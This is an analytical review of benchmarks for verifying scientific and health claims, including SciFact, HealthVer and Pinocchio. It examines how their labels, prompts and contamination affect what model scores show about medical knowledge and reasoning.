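One SciFact claim is "Teaching hospitals provide better care than non-teaching hospitals". An abstract in the larger collection reports that women with gynecological cancers live longer if they are treated at teaching centers. It is unclear whether this supports the claim, because the abstract concerns one group of diseases and the claim is about care in general.

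Annotators examined 206 relevant pairs of claims and evidence and found that the two differed in scope in 91 pairs (44%). The evidence was more specific than the claim in 53 cases and more general in 18. In the other 20, it was about something closely related, such as a different imaging technique.

Wadden and colleagues followed a rule from FEVER for assigning labels in such cases:

| The abstract... | Label |
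|---|---|
| supports a special case of the claim | Supports |
| supports a more general claim | Not enough information |
| refutes a special case of the claim | Not enough information |
| refutes a more general claim | Refutes |

By this rule, the cancer study supports the claim about teaching hospitals. The rule makes sense if the claim means that teaching hospitals provide better care in at least some areas, since one area is enough to establish that. If the claim means every area, the rule is backwards, because one bad result would refute the claim but one good result would not establish it. Readers probably take a medical claim to mean "usually" or "on average", and one result can neither establish nor refute that.

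The rule also conflicts with at least one label in the original dataset. The claim in the coreference example is that "low saturated fat diets have adverse effects on the development of infants". The abstract reports that infants on such a diet had neurological development at least as good as that of the other infants. SciFact's label is "refutes", but neurological development is only one part of development, so under the later rule the label should be "not enough information".

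A label can't show this kind of partial match, and Wadden and colleagues propose that systems also rewrite the claim to match the study. For the cancer abstract, the rewritten claim would be that teaching hospitals provide better gynecological cancer care. A reader would then know under what conditions the claim probably holds.

A related problem arises when a claim states several conditions and the evidence contradicts only one. SciFact largely avoids this problem by limiting each claim to one finding. In *When Verification Fails* (April 2026), Liu, Rao and colleagues tested for it with claims about clinical trial reports, scientific tables and charts. They note that false claims in existing tests usually have one prominent error, such as a changed number. A model can reject these by checking only the most prominent part of the claim.

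GPT-5-mini wrote false claims whose prominent parts are correct. One is based on a breast cancer trial that was open only to Japanese women. The claim gives the right cancer type and tumor size, but says that women of any geographic or ethnic background can enroll. One of the researchers checked all the claims and discarded about 15%, most of them because they were ambiguous.

On the trial reports, three of the eight commercial models did as follows:

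| Model | True claims accepted | Ordinary false claims rejected | False claims with a less prominent error rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2% | 94.1% | 88.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.7% | 91.6% | 86.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.1% | 86.6% | 73.9% |

With about 200 claims of each kind, a five-point drop is about eleven claims, so the results for GPT-5.4 and Claude are only moderate evidence of a problem. Gemini's drop is stronger evidence, and it was twice as large on charts, from 87.3% to 60.6%.

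Claude's smaller drop may reflect caution more than skill, since it also rejected almost a quarter of the true claims. Liu and colleagues tested this idea by telling Gemini to split each claim into parts and accept it only if the evidence supported every part. The instruction made Gemini stricter but no better at telling true claims from false ones. It caught more of the less prominent errors but also rejected more true claims, which brought its results closer to Claude's.

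Liu and colleagues conclude that models can find the relevant facts but fail to combine them. Their example doesn't illustrate this well. The trial report states that only Japanese women are eligible, and this sentence refutes the claim on its own, so a model that accepted the claim would only have overlooked a condition.

### False claims from the web

Some people who spread false health claims believe them, and they don't produce them by reversing a finding in a journal. Sarrouti, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence-based Fact-Checking of Health-related Claims*, therefore collected claims as they appear online. To build their dataset, HealthVer, they entered 80 common questions about COVID-19 into Bing and took 1,855 claims from the results, mostly from news articles, blogs and social media. They matched these claims with passages from research abstracts to make 14,330 pairs.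 Agreement between annotators was about the same as for SciFact, with a kappa of 0.76.

Many of these claims contain several facts, such as "Dogs and cats can get covid, but cats are more susceptible to infection". Sarrouti and colleagues label a claim "supports" if the evidence supports one of its facts and leaves the others open. A study showing only that dogs can catch the virus would count as support for the whole claim. Liu and colleagues would reject the claim on the same evidence, since they require support for every part. A model can give a sensible answer and still be marked wrong on one of these tests, unless the prompt explains which rule applies.

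Vague wording can also make a claim hard to label. One claim is "COVID-19 Cases Drop in Warm Weather, But Not Much", and the evidence is a study in which each additional degree Celsius reduced growth by 13 to 17 cases a day. Sarrouti and colleagues acknowledge that annotators could defend any of the three labels. An annotator could choose "supports" because the study found a drop, "refutes" because the drop seems too small to matter, or the third label because the passage doesn't specify which cases it means.

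The standard of support is also loose. For the claim that vitamin D lowers the risk of COVID-19, HealthVer applies the label "supports" to a study in which people who were probably deficient in the vitamin tested positive more often. The deficiency could be a sign of poor health or old age rather than a cause of infection. The passage labeled "refutes" reports no correlation between vitamin D and recovery or death rates across 51 countries, but the claim is about the risk of catching the disease.

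HealthVer seems harder than SciFact for systems trained on each dataset. *Robust Claim Verification Through Fact Detection* (Jafari and Allan, 2024) reports that MultiVerS had an F1 of 70.4 on SciFact and 60.6 on HealthVer. Jafari and Allan suggest that refuted claims are more challenging when they come from real life than when someone writes them by negating a supported claim.

Training on one dataset also helped little with the other. Sarrouti and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on SciFact and tested it on HealthVer, where it had a macro-F1 of 0.37, half the 0.74 it reached after training on HealthVer. They attribute the gap to SciFact's artificial claims. But SciFact also has far fewer training examples, 809 against 10,590, and its claims labeled "not enough information" come without evidence sentences. Either difference could explain much of the gap.

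Natural claims also contain clues to their labels. On HealthVer, a model that saw only the claim was right 50% of the time, ten points more than if it had always chosen the most common label. Sarrouti and colleagues emphasize the gap between this and the 81% that the same model reached with evidence. Some of the clues may come from their splitting the dataset by claim rather than by question. A model tested on one claim about vitamin D could have trained on several others and learned what studies of vitamin D tend to find.

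### Recent results with evidence in hand

In November 2026, *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* compared three small open models on 2,035 claims, 448 from SciFact and 1,587 from CliniFact, a dataset of claims about clinical research. The models received the five most relevant sentences from each claim's source text. The comparison also included an inference model, an older kind of system trained only to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

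| Model | Macro-F1, all claims | F1 on "contradict" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Inference model | 0.32 | 0.25 |

The inference model scored low mostly because of how the study turned its output into verdicts. For each sentence, the model gave probabilities for "supports", "contradicts" and "neutral". The study ignored the neutral probability, and if either of the other two made up at least 52% of what remained, it became the verdict. "Not enough evidence" was therefore possible only when the two were almost equal, between 48% and 52% each. For one claim, the model put 97% of its probability on "neutral", and the verdict was still "support".

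The threshold came from a tuning set of 166 SciFact claims. None were labeled "not enough evidence", so tuning did not penalize a rule that almost never produced that label. In the full test, half of the claims had that label, and the inference model got only 5% of those right.

All 152 "contradict" claims came from SciFact and all 1,025 "not enough evidence" claims came from CliniFact, so a model's score on either label also depends on how well it handles that dataset's style and subject matter. On the SciFact claims alone, the inference model was 74% accurate, and the three language models were between 70% and 78% accurate. Always answering "support" would have given 66%. The language models' large lead over the inference model came almost entirely from CliniFact.

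The study also tested a cautious combination of the inference model and a language model. It answered "support" or "contradict" only if both models agreed on that verdict, and otherwise answered "not enough evidence". The combination did worse than each language model alone. With Qwen3, it corrected 11 of Qwen3's mistakes but overrode 133 of its correct verdicts.

Larger models do better when given the evidence, including the three from late 2024 Chen and colleagues tested on SciFact. For the leading models of 2026, the closest comparison is SciClaimEval, a competition in which systems judge scientific claims against evidence such as tables. *SciTrue* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached a macro-F1 of 0.980 on the test set, with the evidence given as images. The claims come in pairs, and Fable 5 judged both claims correctly in 98% of the pairs. Finding the evidence remains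 harder, at least for the systems Usmanova and colleagues tested on SciFact, the best of which had a macro-F1 of 0.70.

SciFact may be unable to measure performance as high as Fable 5's because its annotators disagreed so often. *DeepFact* (2026) re-examined cases where a model's verdict differed from a dataset's label. In some of the SciFact cases, the label did not match the evidence meant to justify it.

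## Pinocchio and the step from a low score to missing knowledge

PubHealth and SciFact give a model text to read along with each claim. Pinocchio provides no such text and tests what the model can judge from memory. Hu, Chen and colleagues built the test from ten existing datasets and described it in *Do Large Language Models Know About Facts?* (2023). They later published the paper at a machine learning conference as *Towards Understanding Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2024).

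Pinocchio's 20,713 questions, most of them about general knowledge or politics, are divided into seven parts. The "domain-specific" part has 2,608 questions from PubHealth and SciFact. Hu and colleagues included it because checking scientific claims requires background knowledge, reasoning about quantities and an understanding of statistical language. Ten undergraduates rewrote the claims as questions, such as "Does a deficiency of vitamin B6 decrease blood levels of homocysteine?" The model answers "Yes", "No" or "Not Sure Enough". The labeled answer is "Yes" for 1,156 of the domain-specific questions, "No" for 715 and "Not Sure Enough" for 737.

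### The scores of 2023

Hu and colleagues tested eleven models, all now obsolete. They used four prompts, with or without worked examples and with or without step-by-step reasoning. The table gives the accuracy of five models on the domain-specific part, and their macro-F1 with the last prompt.

| | No examples | No examples, reasoning | Examples | Examples, reasoning | Macro-F1, last prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
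| BLOOM-7B | 30.1% | 27.3% | 29.3% | 11.8% | 0.16 |
| LLaMA-7B | 27.1% | 20.0% | 39.3% | 23.6% | 0.25 |
| Vicuna-7B | 33.6% | 47.4% | 33.9% | 44.3% | 0.39 |
| Vicuna-13B | 43.1% | 43.6% | 47.4% | 43.5% | 0.40 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 42.5% | 41.4% | 42.0% | 38.7% | 0.40 |
| Always "Yes" | 44.3% | 44.3% | 44.3% | 44.3% | 0.20 |
| Random guessing | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.33 |

The majority baseline is 1,156 out of 2,608, or 44.3%. With examples and reasoning, GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, scored below it, and Vicuna-7B, a small open model, matched it. No model exceeded 47.4% with any prompt.

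Comparing the models with a program that always answers "Yes" is a little unfair, because choosing that strategy requires knowing that "Yes" is the most common label, and the models had not seen the labels. Random guessing is a better comparison. Vicuna-7B has the same accuracy as the "Yes" program but nearly twice its macro-F1, so it must have told some of the questions apart. Still, the best macro-F1 of any model on this part was 0.41, not far above the 0.33 for random guessing.

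### From the score to the conclusion

Hu and colleagues conclude that language models "still lack factual knowledge". Applied to health and science, the argument would run as follows:

1. The label of each question is the true answer.
2. "Not Sure Enough" means the same thing for every question.
3. When a model's answer differs from the label, the cause is missing knowledge and not the format of the test or the wording of the prompt.
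4. The questions test background knowledge, reasoning about quantities and statistical language.
5. Models score low, so they lack these things.

Hu and colleagues don't lay out the argument this way, but their conclusion depends on something close to each of the first four statements. They do defend the labels, and they attribute the low scores to models learning mostly from general, outdated text.

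### Whether the labels are true

Two of the researchers checked 210 questions, which they describe as ten for each label in each of the seven parts. They judged 92.4% of the labels correct, or 194 of the 210. (One part has no "Not Sure Enough" questions, so ten per label would actually make 200.)

Only about 30 of these questions can have been domain-specific, and Hu and colleagues don't report the result for them separately. The accuracy of the domain-specific labels could be anywhere from 47%, if all 16 wrong labels were among those 30, to 100%, if none were. Neither extreme is likely, but two computer scientists would find wrong labels hardest to notice in health and science.

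The students also relabeled 400 of each other's questions and agreed on 85.6%. In a random sample of that size, about 50 questions would be domain-specific. This agreement mostly shows that the students read the sources the same way. It can't show that the sources are right, and Hu and colleagues warn against treating the labels as established truth.

The source datasets give some reason for doubt. PubHealth turned star ratings of news stories into labels, and SciFact's labels describe a claim's relation to one abstract. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the original labels depend on evidence, but write that in Pinocchio "we only need to judge the factuality of the question". Even with the abstract removed, a SciFact label still describes how the claim relates to that abstract, not whether the claim is true.

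It is hard to measure how often the two differ. In *Real PMIDs, Wrong Papers*, Saqlain (2026) had two small Google models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, check 100 SciFact claims by searching the medical database PubMed. The models rarely found the abstract on which a label was based, but their verdicts matched the labels on 75% of the "supports" and "refutes" claims for which they had not seen it. Most of these labels therefore agree with other research, or at least with what the models learned of it in training. The other 25% may be mistakes by the models, or claims on which the cited abstract and the rest of the literature disagree.

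The fact-checking program in *DeepFact* searches the web, and it matched 84.6% of the SciFact labels it was tested on. An audit of the disagreements raised its estimated accuracy to 94.7%, so about two thirds of its apparent errors had some other explanation, such as an ambiguous claim or evidence that didn't fit the label. The audit could only raise the score, because it covered only disagreements and couldn't find cases where the program and the label were both wrong.

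Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, found little wrong with SciFact. They examined 90 of its claims, removed one as ambiguous and changed only a few labels. However, they judged each claim only against its abstract, so they would have missed a true claim that the abstract contradicts. They also merged "refutes" and "not enough information" into a single label, so they would have missed any confusion between the two.

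SciFact's "supports" and "refutes" labels thus seem to be a tolerable guide to what is true. Its third label is not.

### What "Not Sure Enough" means

Pinocchio has one label for claims that someone can't reach a verdict on, whether the source doesn't address the claim, the question is unsettled, or the person lacks the knowledge. With the claim that vitamin D lowers the risk of COVID-19, for example, the study at hand might be about bone strength, the trials might conflict, or the person might never have read anything on the subject.

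| What is missing | Where it comes from | What a well-informed model should answer from memory |
|---|---|---|
| The source is silent | SciFact: the abstracts don't settle the claim | "Yes" or "No", if other studies settle it |
| The question is unsettled | PubHealth: fact-checkers found the claim unproven | "Not Sure Enough" |
| The model is ignorant | The ordinary meaning of "not sure enough" | "Yes" or "No" |

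The "Not Sure Enough" label must cover claims from both sources, because SciFact has only 516 claims labeled "not enough information" and PubHealth has only 348 labeled "unproven". If Hu and colleagues kept the original labels, at least 221 of their 737 "Not Sure Enough" questions came from PubHealth. At least 389 came from SciFact, unless they also gave this label to PubHealth's "mixture" claims. In that case the label would have a fourth meaning, that the claim is partly true.

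The worked examples in the prompts make this worse, because a model that learned from them would have no consistent rule to follow. In one, the answer to whether Don Bradman retired from soccer is "Not Sure Enough" because he played cricket, though many people would answer "No". In another, about whether a tax reform encourages innovation, the reason given is that the effects are complex. In a third, about school closures in Germany, the reason is that the number of states that closed their schools is unknown.

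A model's knowledge can even lower its score. A model that knew the answer to every "Yes" and "No" question and never said it was unsure would score 72%. A model that knew nothing and always said it was unsure would score 28%, and would be credited with knowing those answers.

Saqlain's results show how much this can matter for recent models. He tested the two Gemini models on the same 100 SciFact claims, first from memory and then with the gold abstracts. Their accuracy from memory was 55% and 59%. These scores look poor, but the number of correct verdicts for each label, calculated from his percentages, changes how to interpret them.

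| Label | Gemini 3.1, from memory | Gemini 3.1, with abstracts | Gemini 3.5, from memory | Gemini 3.5, with abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports or refutes (64 claims) | 53 | 58 | 53 | 48 |
| Not enough information (36 claims) | 2 | 28 | 6 | 31 |
| All (100 claims) | 55 | 86 | 59 | 79 |

Answering from memory, both models were right on 83% of the claims that have a definite verdict. Always answering "supports" would be right on about 62% of such claims in SciFact as a whole. Most of the models' errors were on the other 36 claims, which are labeled "not enough information" but to which the models usually gave a definite verdict. Some of those verdicts may well have been true.

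Saqlain attributes the gap between the two settings to the difficulty of finding the right papers. But the abstracts made little difference on the 64 claims, and they seem to have hurt Gemini 3.5 slightly. Nearly all of the gain came from the label that describes the abstract, which a model can't predict from medical knowledge alone.

Both models appeared long after SciFact, so they could have seen its labels in training. But if they had memorized the labels, they should also have done well on the 36 claims. They probably learned the facts from the cited studies, or others like them.

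A model with these rates would score between 61% and 64% on a test with Pinocchio's mix of labels. A reader who saw only that score might conclude that the model lacked a lot of knowledge.

### Format and prompting

BLOOM-7B answered 30.1% of the domain-specific questions correctly when the prompt had no examples, and 11.8% when it included examples and reasoning. Only the prompt changed, so lost knowledge can't explain the drop. The 11.8% score is so far below random guessing that the model must often have failed to give a usable answer. Another model, OPT-6.7B, repeated the question until it ran out of space when its prompt had no examples.

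The better models' scores also depended on the prompt. Vicuna-7B scored 33.6% without examples and 47.4% when Hu and colleagues added "Let's think step by step". The difference, about 360 questions, is far larger than chance could produce. Part of the gain may come from knowledge that the model could recall only by reasoning. Whether or not it does, the lower score did not measure everything the model knew.

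Vicuna-7B is LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on conversations that people had shared online. This training teaches a model how to answer questions and probably adds little medical knowledge. When the prompt included examples and reasoning, Vicuna answered 44.3% of the questions correctly and LLaMA 23.6%. With examples alone, LLaMA scored 39.3% and Vicuna 33.9%. Anyone who used these scores to judge which model knew more about health would reach opposite conclusions depending on the prompt.

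Hu and colleagues also compared ten prompts on a random sample of 200 domain-specific questions, apparently with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Accuracy was 42.5% with two worked examples and 34.0% with twelve, a difference of 17 questions. Whether this is more than chance depends on the standard error, which for an accuracy p on n questions is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

The standard error is 3.5 points for the first score and 3.3 for the second. If the two prompts had used different questions, the standard error of the difference would be √(3.5² + 3.3²), or 4.8 points. The 95% confidence interval would then run from about −1 to 18 points, so the true difference could be zero.

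Both prompts used the same 200 questions, which makes the comparison more precise. The difference would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level if no more than 75 questions were right with one prompt and wrong with the other, but Hu and colleagues don't report that number. Also, 42.5% and 34.0% are the highest and lowest of ten results, which would differ noticeably even if all the prompts were equally good. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that extra examples lower accuracy. On Pinocchio's questions about changing facts, accuracy rose from 41.0% with two examples to 47.0% with twelve.

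Some of the twelve examples also have the wrong explanation, at least as Hu and colleagues print them. A question about a film's ratings is followed by an explanation about the founders of Nike, and the explanation about the film follows a question about German schools.

Some findings do support missing knowledge as the explanation for the low score. On the domain-specific sample, GPT-3.5-Turbo got only one more question right when the claims were rewritten as questions. Taking a majority vote over several of the model's answers, or letting it revise its answer after feedback, gave 42.0%, no better than showing it two examples. If the model had known most of the answers and merely expressed them badly, one of these methods should probably have helped more.

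Hu and colleagues also read 100 answers in which models explained their reasoning. In 51 of them, the reasoning was flawed and the answer was wrong, as we would expect if the model lacked the knowledge. In seven, the model reasoned well or had the right facts but gave the wrong answer. In one of these seven, the model wrote that a vitamin B6 deficiency lets homocysteine build up in the blood, then concluded that a deficiency can decrease it.

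By this count, about one in eight wrong answers did not come from missing facts. The true share may be higher, because some of the 51 are debatable. One of them concerned whether police had made over a dozen arrests after a rally. The model answered that there had been several but the exact number was unclear. The label is "Yes", although the wording in the evidence is "about a dozen".

Asking a model a question is also only one way to find out what it has stored. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) compares several methods on Phi-4-mini, a small model from 2025. It scores how well each method separates true claims from false ones, with 100 as the maximum. For claims about little-known facts, asking the model for its judgment scored 63, and a method trained on labeled examples scored 82. The average gap over nine datasets was much smaller, 69 against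 73, and none of the nine was PubHealth or SciFact. The trained method may also have learned clues from the labels. Still, the result for little-known facts makes it risky to treat a model's answers as a measure of what it has stored, especially in specialized fields.

### Whether the questions test what makes science difficult

A low score on the domain-specific part can't show whether models struggled with background knowledge, quantities or statistical language, because Hu and colleagues did not sort the questions by which of these they require. The appendix also does not break down the results by source or label.

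Another part of Pinocchio, drawn from Wikipedia articles and tables, is sorted by the main kind of reasoning each question requires. GPT-3.5-Turbo had a macro-F1 of 0.28 on the 438 questions that mainly required reasoning about numbers, and 0.41 on the 95 that mainly required working out which person or thing was meant. This suggests that numbers were a weakness, but adding up figures in a Wikipedia table is quite different from interpreting a hazard ratio.

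Many of the domain-specific questions may involve none of the three demands. For example, PubHealth contains many news agency headlines, and verifying them mostly requires having read the news.

The explanation based on general training data has a similar weakness. Hu and colleagues base it on a comparison between the parts of Pinocchio. On average, accuracy was 6.4 points lower on the domain-specific, political and multilingual questions than on the other four parts. But the parts differ in how common each label is, and one has only two labels. The table gives the results for GPT-3.5-Turbo when prompted with examples and reasoning.

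| Part of Pinocchio | Majority baseline | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations of facts from Wikipedia | 33.3% | 53.6% | 0.53 |
| Wikipedia tables and text | 49.5% | 44.8% | 0.38 |
| Questions designed to mislead (two labels) | 53.1% | 67.4% | 0.67 |
| Facts that change over time | 57.6% | 37.4% | 0.34 |
| Political and viral claims | 55.5% | 50.4% | 0.43 |
| Health and science | 44.3% | 38.7% | 0.40 |
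| Languages other than English | 38.3% | 41.3% | 0.41 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo had a slightly higher macro-F1 on health and science than on two of the parts that come from Wikipedia, which is among the most general sources of training text. Averaged over all eleven models, health and science had the third-highest macro-F1 of the seven parts. Models may still be trained on too little scientific text, but these scores don't show it. A better test would compare models that differ only in how much medical text they were trained on.

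The inference from Pinocchio's low scores to missing knowledge is weak, though the conclusion was probably right about the models of 2023. Those models were small or early, and they did badly even on questions about Wikipedia. But the scores can't show how much knowledge the models lacked, or what kind.

### When the score is high

There appear to be no published Pinocchio results for models from 2025 or 2026. The closest results are those that Saqlain reports for SciFact, and Garg and Fetzer for PubHealth, when models answer from memory. A leading 2026 model would presumably do better. But inferring from a high score that a model knows a lot about health and science requires assumptions much like those needed to infer missing knowledge from a low score.

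One assumption is that the model hasn't seen the answers. Hu and colleagues posted the raw *Pinocchio* dataset on GitHub, and Hugging Face hosts another copy. PubHealth and SciFact have been public since 2020, and the fact-checks behind many PubHealth claims were online before that. What a model learns from this exposure depends on the source. A model trained on the study behind a SciFact claim has learned a fact about biology, and one trained on a fact-check has learned a verdict and perhaps the reasons for it. A model that has only memorized the word "Yes" next to a question has learned nothing it can use elsewhere, and would probably fail if someone reversed the question.

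Newer tests guard against this by keeping questions secret. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a test of what models know from memory and publishes only some of its questions. Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions, runs the models on the rest. But outsiders can't check the hidden labels for mistakes, and researchers found many of the problems in older datasets through such checks.

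Another assumption is that the wording of the questions doesn't reveal the answers. To test this, Hu and colleagues built a "no context" baseline. It was right on 28.3% of all Pinocchio questions, which they take as evidence that the test is hard to exploit. But always answering "No" would be right on 41% of them. Since the baseline doesn't exploit even the most common label, its low score doesn't rule out subtler clues in the wording. Its name is also puzzling, since none of the models in the test received any context.

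Multiple-choice questions can have the same problem. Most small open models scored above 75% on the UK health guidance test in *Healthy LLMs?*. Reviewers checked a sample of the questions by hand and judged some invalid, yet models answered 60% of those "correctly" on average. Some of the invalid questions may have had only a minor fault, but a model can evidently get a good part of its score from questions that don't work as intended.

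Wrong labels matter more as models improve. If 92.4% of Pinocchio's labels are right, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 92%. A much higher score would mean that the model was reproducing labeling mistakes, almost certainly because it had seen the labels or learned the habits of the people who made them. Below that limit, many of a good model's apparent errors will be errors in the test. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports that cleaning up widely used tests of mathematics, logic and reading often cut models' errors by more than half.

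Wrong labels can also change which model appears to be better. Seo and colleagues examined 1,749 items from 14 fact-checking datasets, including SciFact, and found 6.7% mislabeled and 9.1% ambiguous. Before the corrections, MiniCheck, a small model built for fact-checking, ranked second of nine, ahead of OpenAI's o1. Afterwards, o1 ranked second and MiniCheck ranked fifth.

Better annotators are only a partial solution. In *DeepFact*, specialists with PhD-level training checked claims from AI-written research reports in their own fields. Some were hidden test claims with known answers, most of which contained a deliberately inserted error. The specialists judged only 60.8% of these test claims correctly. They reached 90.9% after three rounds of reviewing the verdicts and evidence of increasingly capable AI systems. *DeepFact* proposes that when a model's verdict differs from a label, the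 model should submit its evidence, and an auditor should correct the label if that evidence is better, before anyone calculates a score. This would suit health claims, whose labels go out of date. It would also make the labels drift toward the verdicts of the models that challenge them, so *DeepFact* plans periodic expert reviews.

Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure, such as a personality trait. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) applies this idea to language models and argues that researchers often report a score as though it were the ability itself, even though contamination, wrong labels and trivial changes in wording can all change the score without changing the ability. Vicuna-7B's results on Pinocchio are a clear example, since the model's accuracy rose by 14 points without any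 change in what it had learned.

Kearns suggests combining many tests of the same ability so that their separate faults average out. This works less well for health claims because the tests share sources. Pinocchio takes its labels from PubHealth and SciFact, so averaging all three would count the same mistakes twice. Kearns also finds that when researchers look for a common ability behind many scores, they often measure little more than model size. Larger models tend to do better at nearly everything, so a model that does well on several health tests may have no particular strength in health.

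## Background knowledge that models hold in memory

Background knowledge is information that someone needs to connect a claim with its evidence but that neither one states, such as the fact that Drosophila is a fruit fly. Reasoning is using that information to reach a conclusion. For example, if rapamycin lengthened the lives of Drosophila, a reader who knows this fact can infer that it lengthened the lives of fruit flies. A model can be good at such inferences and still answer "not enough information" because it lacks one fact. Models can also reason badly from facts they have. One model recalled what a lack of vitamin B6 does to homocysteine but then drew the opposite conclusion.

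When a model gives a wrong verdict, testers can check whether its memory or its reasoning failed by giving it the missing fact and asking again. If it then answers correctly, its reasoning was adequate, and it had either not known the fact or failed to recall it.

### Single facts and rare terms

*Fact or Guesswork?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on statements that require almost no reasoning. The researchers took facts from the Unified Medical Language System, a large database of medical terms and the relations between them. They call the task "one-hop" judgment because each fact links two things directly, such as a drug and one of its ingredients. For each true statement, they made three false ones by swapping in another item of the same type. The dataset has 3,000 questions. All the models tested date from 2024 or earlier.

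| Models | True statements accepted | False statements rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o | 69% | 88% | 83% |
| Claude 3 | 78% | 77% | 77% |
| Llama 3, up to 8B | 39% | 77% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5, up to 3B | 46% | 63% | 59% |
| MeLLaMA 13B, a medical model | 79% | 85% | 83% |
| Always "false" | 0% | 100% | 75% |

The small general models did worse than a program that rejects every statement, but they had some ability to tell true statements from false ones. The Llama models accepted 39% of the true statements and 23% of the false ones.

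Li and colleagues think most models lean toward rejecting medical statements. They may be right, but random swaps also produce false statements that are easy to reject, such as one that a multivitamin tablet contains the cholesterol drug Lipitor, though GPT-4o mini accepted it. Some labels are also doubtful. The dataset labels as true a statement that the gastrointestinal tract is the main site of a certain bile duct growth. GPT-4o mini rejected this, and a doctor might too, since the bile ducts aren't usually considered part of that tract.

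Accuracy varied widely by subject, from 41% on signs and symptoms to 95% on proteins. Li and colleagues attribute the low scores to rare terms, such as "swallow syncope", which means fainting while swallowing. They counted how often terms appear in PubMed and found that subjects with low accuracy tended to have less common terms. This is consistent with their explanation but is weak evidence for it, because they compared only the five best and five worst subjects and report no correlation coefficient. Another of their examples of a rare term, asterixis, is a hand tremor that medical students learn as a standard sign of liver failure.

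The researchers also gave the models facts from the database the statements came from. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 85% to 96.5%, and the share of true statements it accepted rose from 64% to 99%. It had evidently understood the statements, so most of its earlier errors came from facts it didn't know or couldn't recall.

Models are still likely to make mistakes about rare facts, because training leaves a weaker trace of them. Each time a fact appears in the training texts, it changes the model's parameters, and a common fact can appear thousands of times, in many different wordings. *LABEL* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) cites earlier work in which models answered a question more accurately when more training documents were relevant to it.

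Studies of this kind usually count how often a name, such as a drug's, occurs. These counts can't explain why a model would know what a famous drug treats but not who must avoid it, since both facts involve the same name. Rayeed and colleagues therefore compared different facts about the same drug.

### What a drug treats and who must avoid it

A contraindication is a condition that makes a drug too dangerous to take. For example, people with myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles, must not take the antibiotic ciprofloxacin because it can make the weakness worse. A study published by Rayeed and colleagues in November 2026 examined how often texts mention contraindications and how well models recall them.

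They chose 574 drugs from a medical database and randomly picked three approved uses and three contraindications for each. For each drug, they then searched its Wikipedia article and 40 research abstracts from PubMed for the name of each disease or a synonym. Half of the abstracts came from a search for the drug's harms, so that the sample would not favor papers about treatment. The table combines the Wikipedia and PubMed results, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

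| | Named | Not named | Share named | Odds of being named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 500 | 1,222 | 29.0% | 0.41 |
| Contraindications | 274 | 1,448 | 15.9% | 0.19 |

The odds are the number named divided by the number not named. Dividing 0.41 by 0.19 gives an odds ratio of about 2.16, but this treats all the drugs as one group. To compare each drug only with itself, Rayeed and colleagues used a formula that, with three facts of each kind per drug, reduces to

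odds ratio = Σ (named uses × unnamed contraindications) / Σ (unnamed uses × named contraindications)

where Σ means adding up over all the drugs. Suppose the texts name two of a drug's three uses and one of its three contraindications. The drug adds 2 × 2 = 4 to the top of the fraction and 1 × 1 = 1 to the bottom. A drug whose texts name everything or nothing adds zero to both, so it can't affect the result. Over all 574 drugs, the ratio is 2.19. This is a ratio of odds, so it doesn't mean that the texts name uses 2.19 times as often. They name them 1.8 times as often.

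The gap may exist partly because the database lists about three times as many contraindications as uses for drugs, and no article includes them all. On Wikipedia, the gap was 14 percentage points for drugs with three to five facts of the relevant kind in the database, and under two points for drugs with 13 or more. Adjusting for the number of facts narrowed the gap but did not remove it.

Official drug labels, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires, show no such gap. Labels for 472 drugs named 23.7% of the drugs' uses and 22.9% of their contraindications, so contraindications are not simply harder to find by searching for disease names. However, only 2.6% of the contraindications appeared in the section headed "Contraindications". Most of the others that the labels named were in the warnings, so the study is largely about reasons for caution and only partly about strict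 prohibitions.

Rayeed and colleagues wrote 600 questions for each kind of fact, each with five possible answers, and gave them to five sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from 2024. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. "B" stands for billions of parameters.

| | 0.5B | 14B | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved uses | 31.5% | 49.8% | 18.3 |
| Unapproved uses | 28.5% | 35.8% | 7.3 |
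| Contraindications | 22.2% | 27.2% | 5.0 |

A lack of safety facts in ordinary text can't fully explain why models fail on drug safety, as Rayeed and colleagues conclude it does, at least if Wikipedia is the measure. In their test, Wikipedia named 101 of the 600 uses and 40 of the 600 contraindications. The 14B model was right on 84% of the named uses but only 40% of the named contraindications. If Wikipedia had named as many contraindications as uses, and the model had been right on 40% of the added ones too, its accuracy on contraindications would have been about 28.6% instead of 27.2%, still 21 points below its accuracy on uses.

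The important factor may be how often a fact recurs across the whole training text, not whether one encyclopedia contains it. The study didn't measure this because most developers keep their training text secret. Rayeed and colleagues suggest counting how often facts appear in OLMo-2's training data, which is public.

They also tested whether models can use safety facts supplied with the question. Three models with 7B to 8B parameters received a short passage from Wikipedia and PubMed with each question. When the passage named the disease, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on contraindications and 11.1 points on uses. By this measure, the models used stated safety facts at least as well as they used stated benefits.

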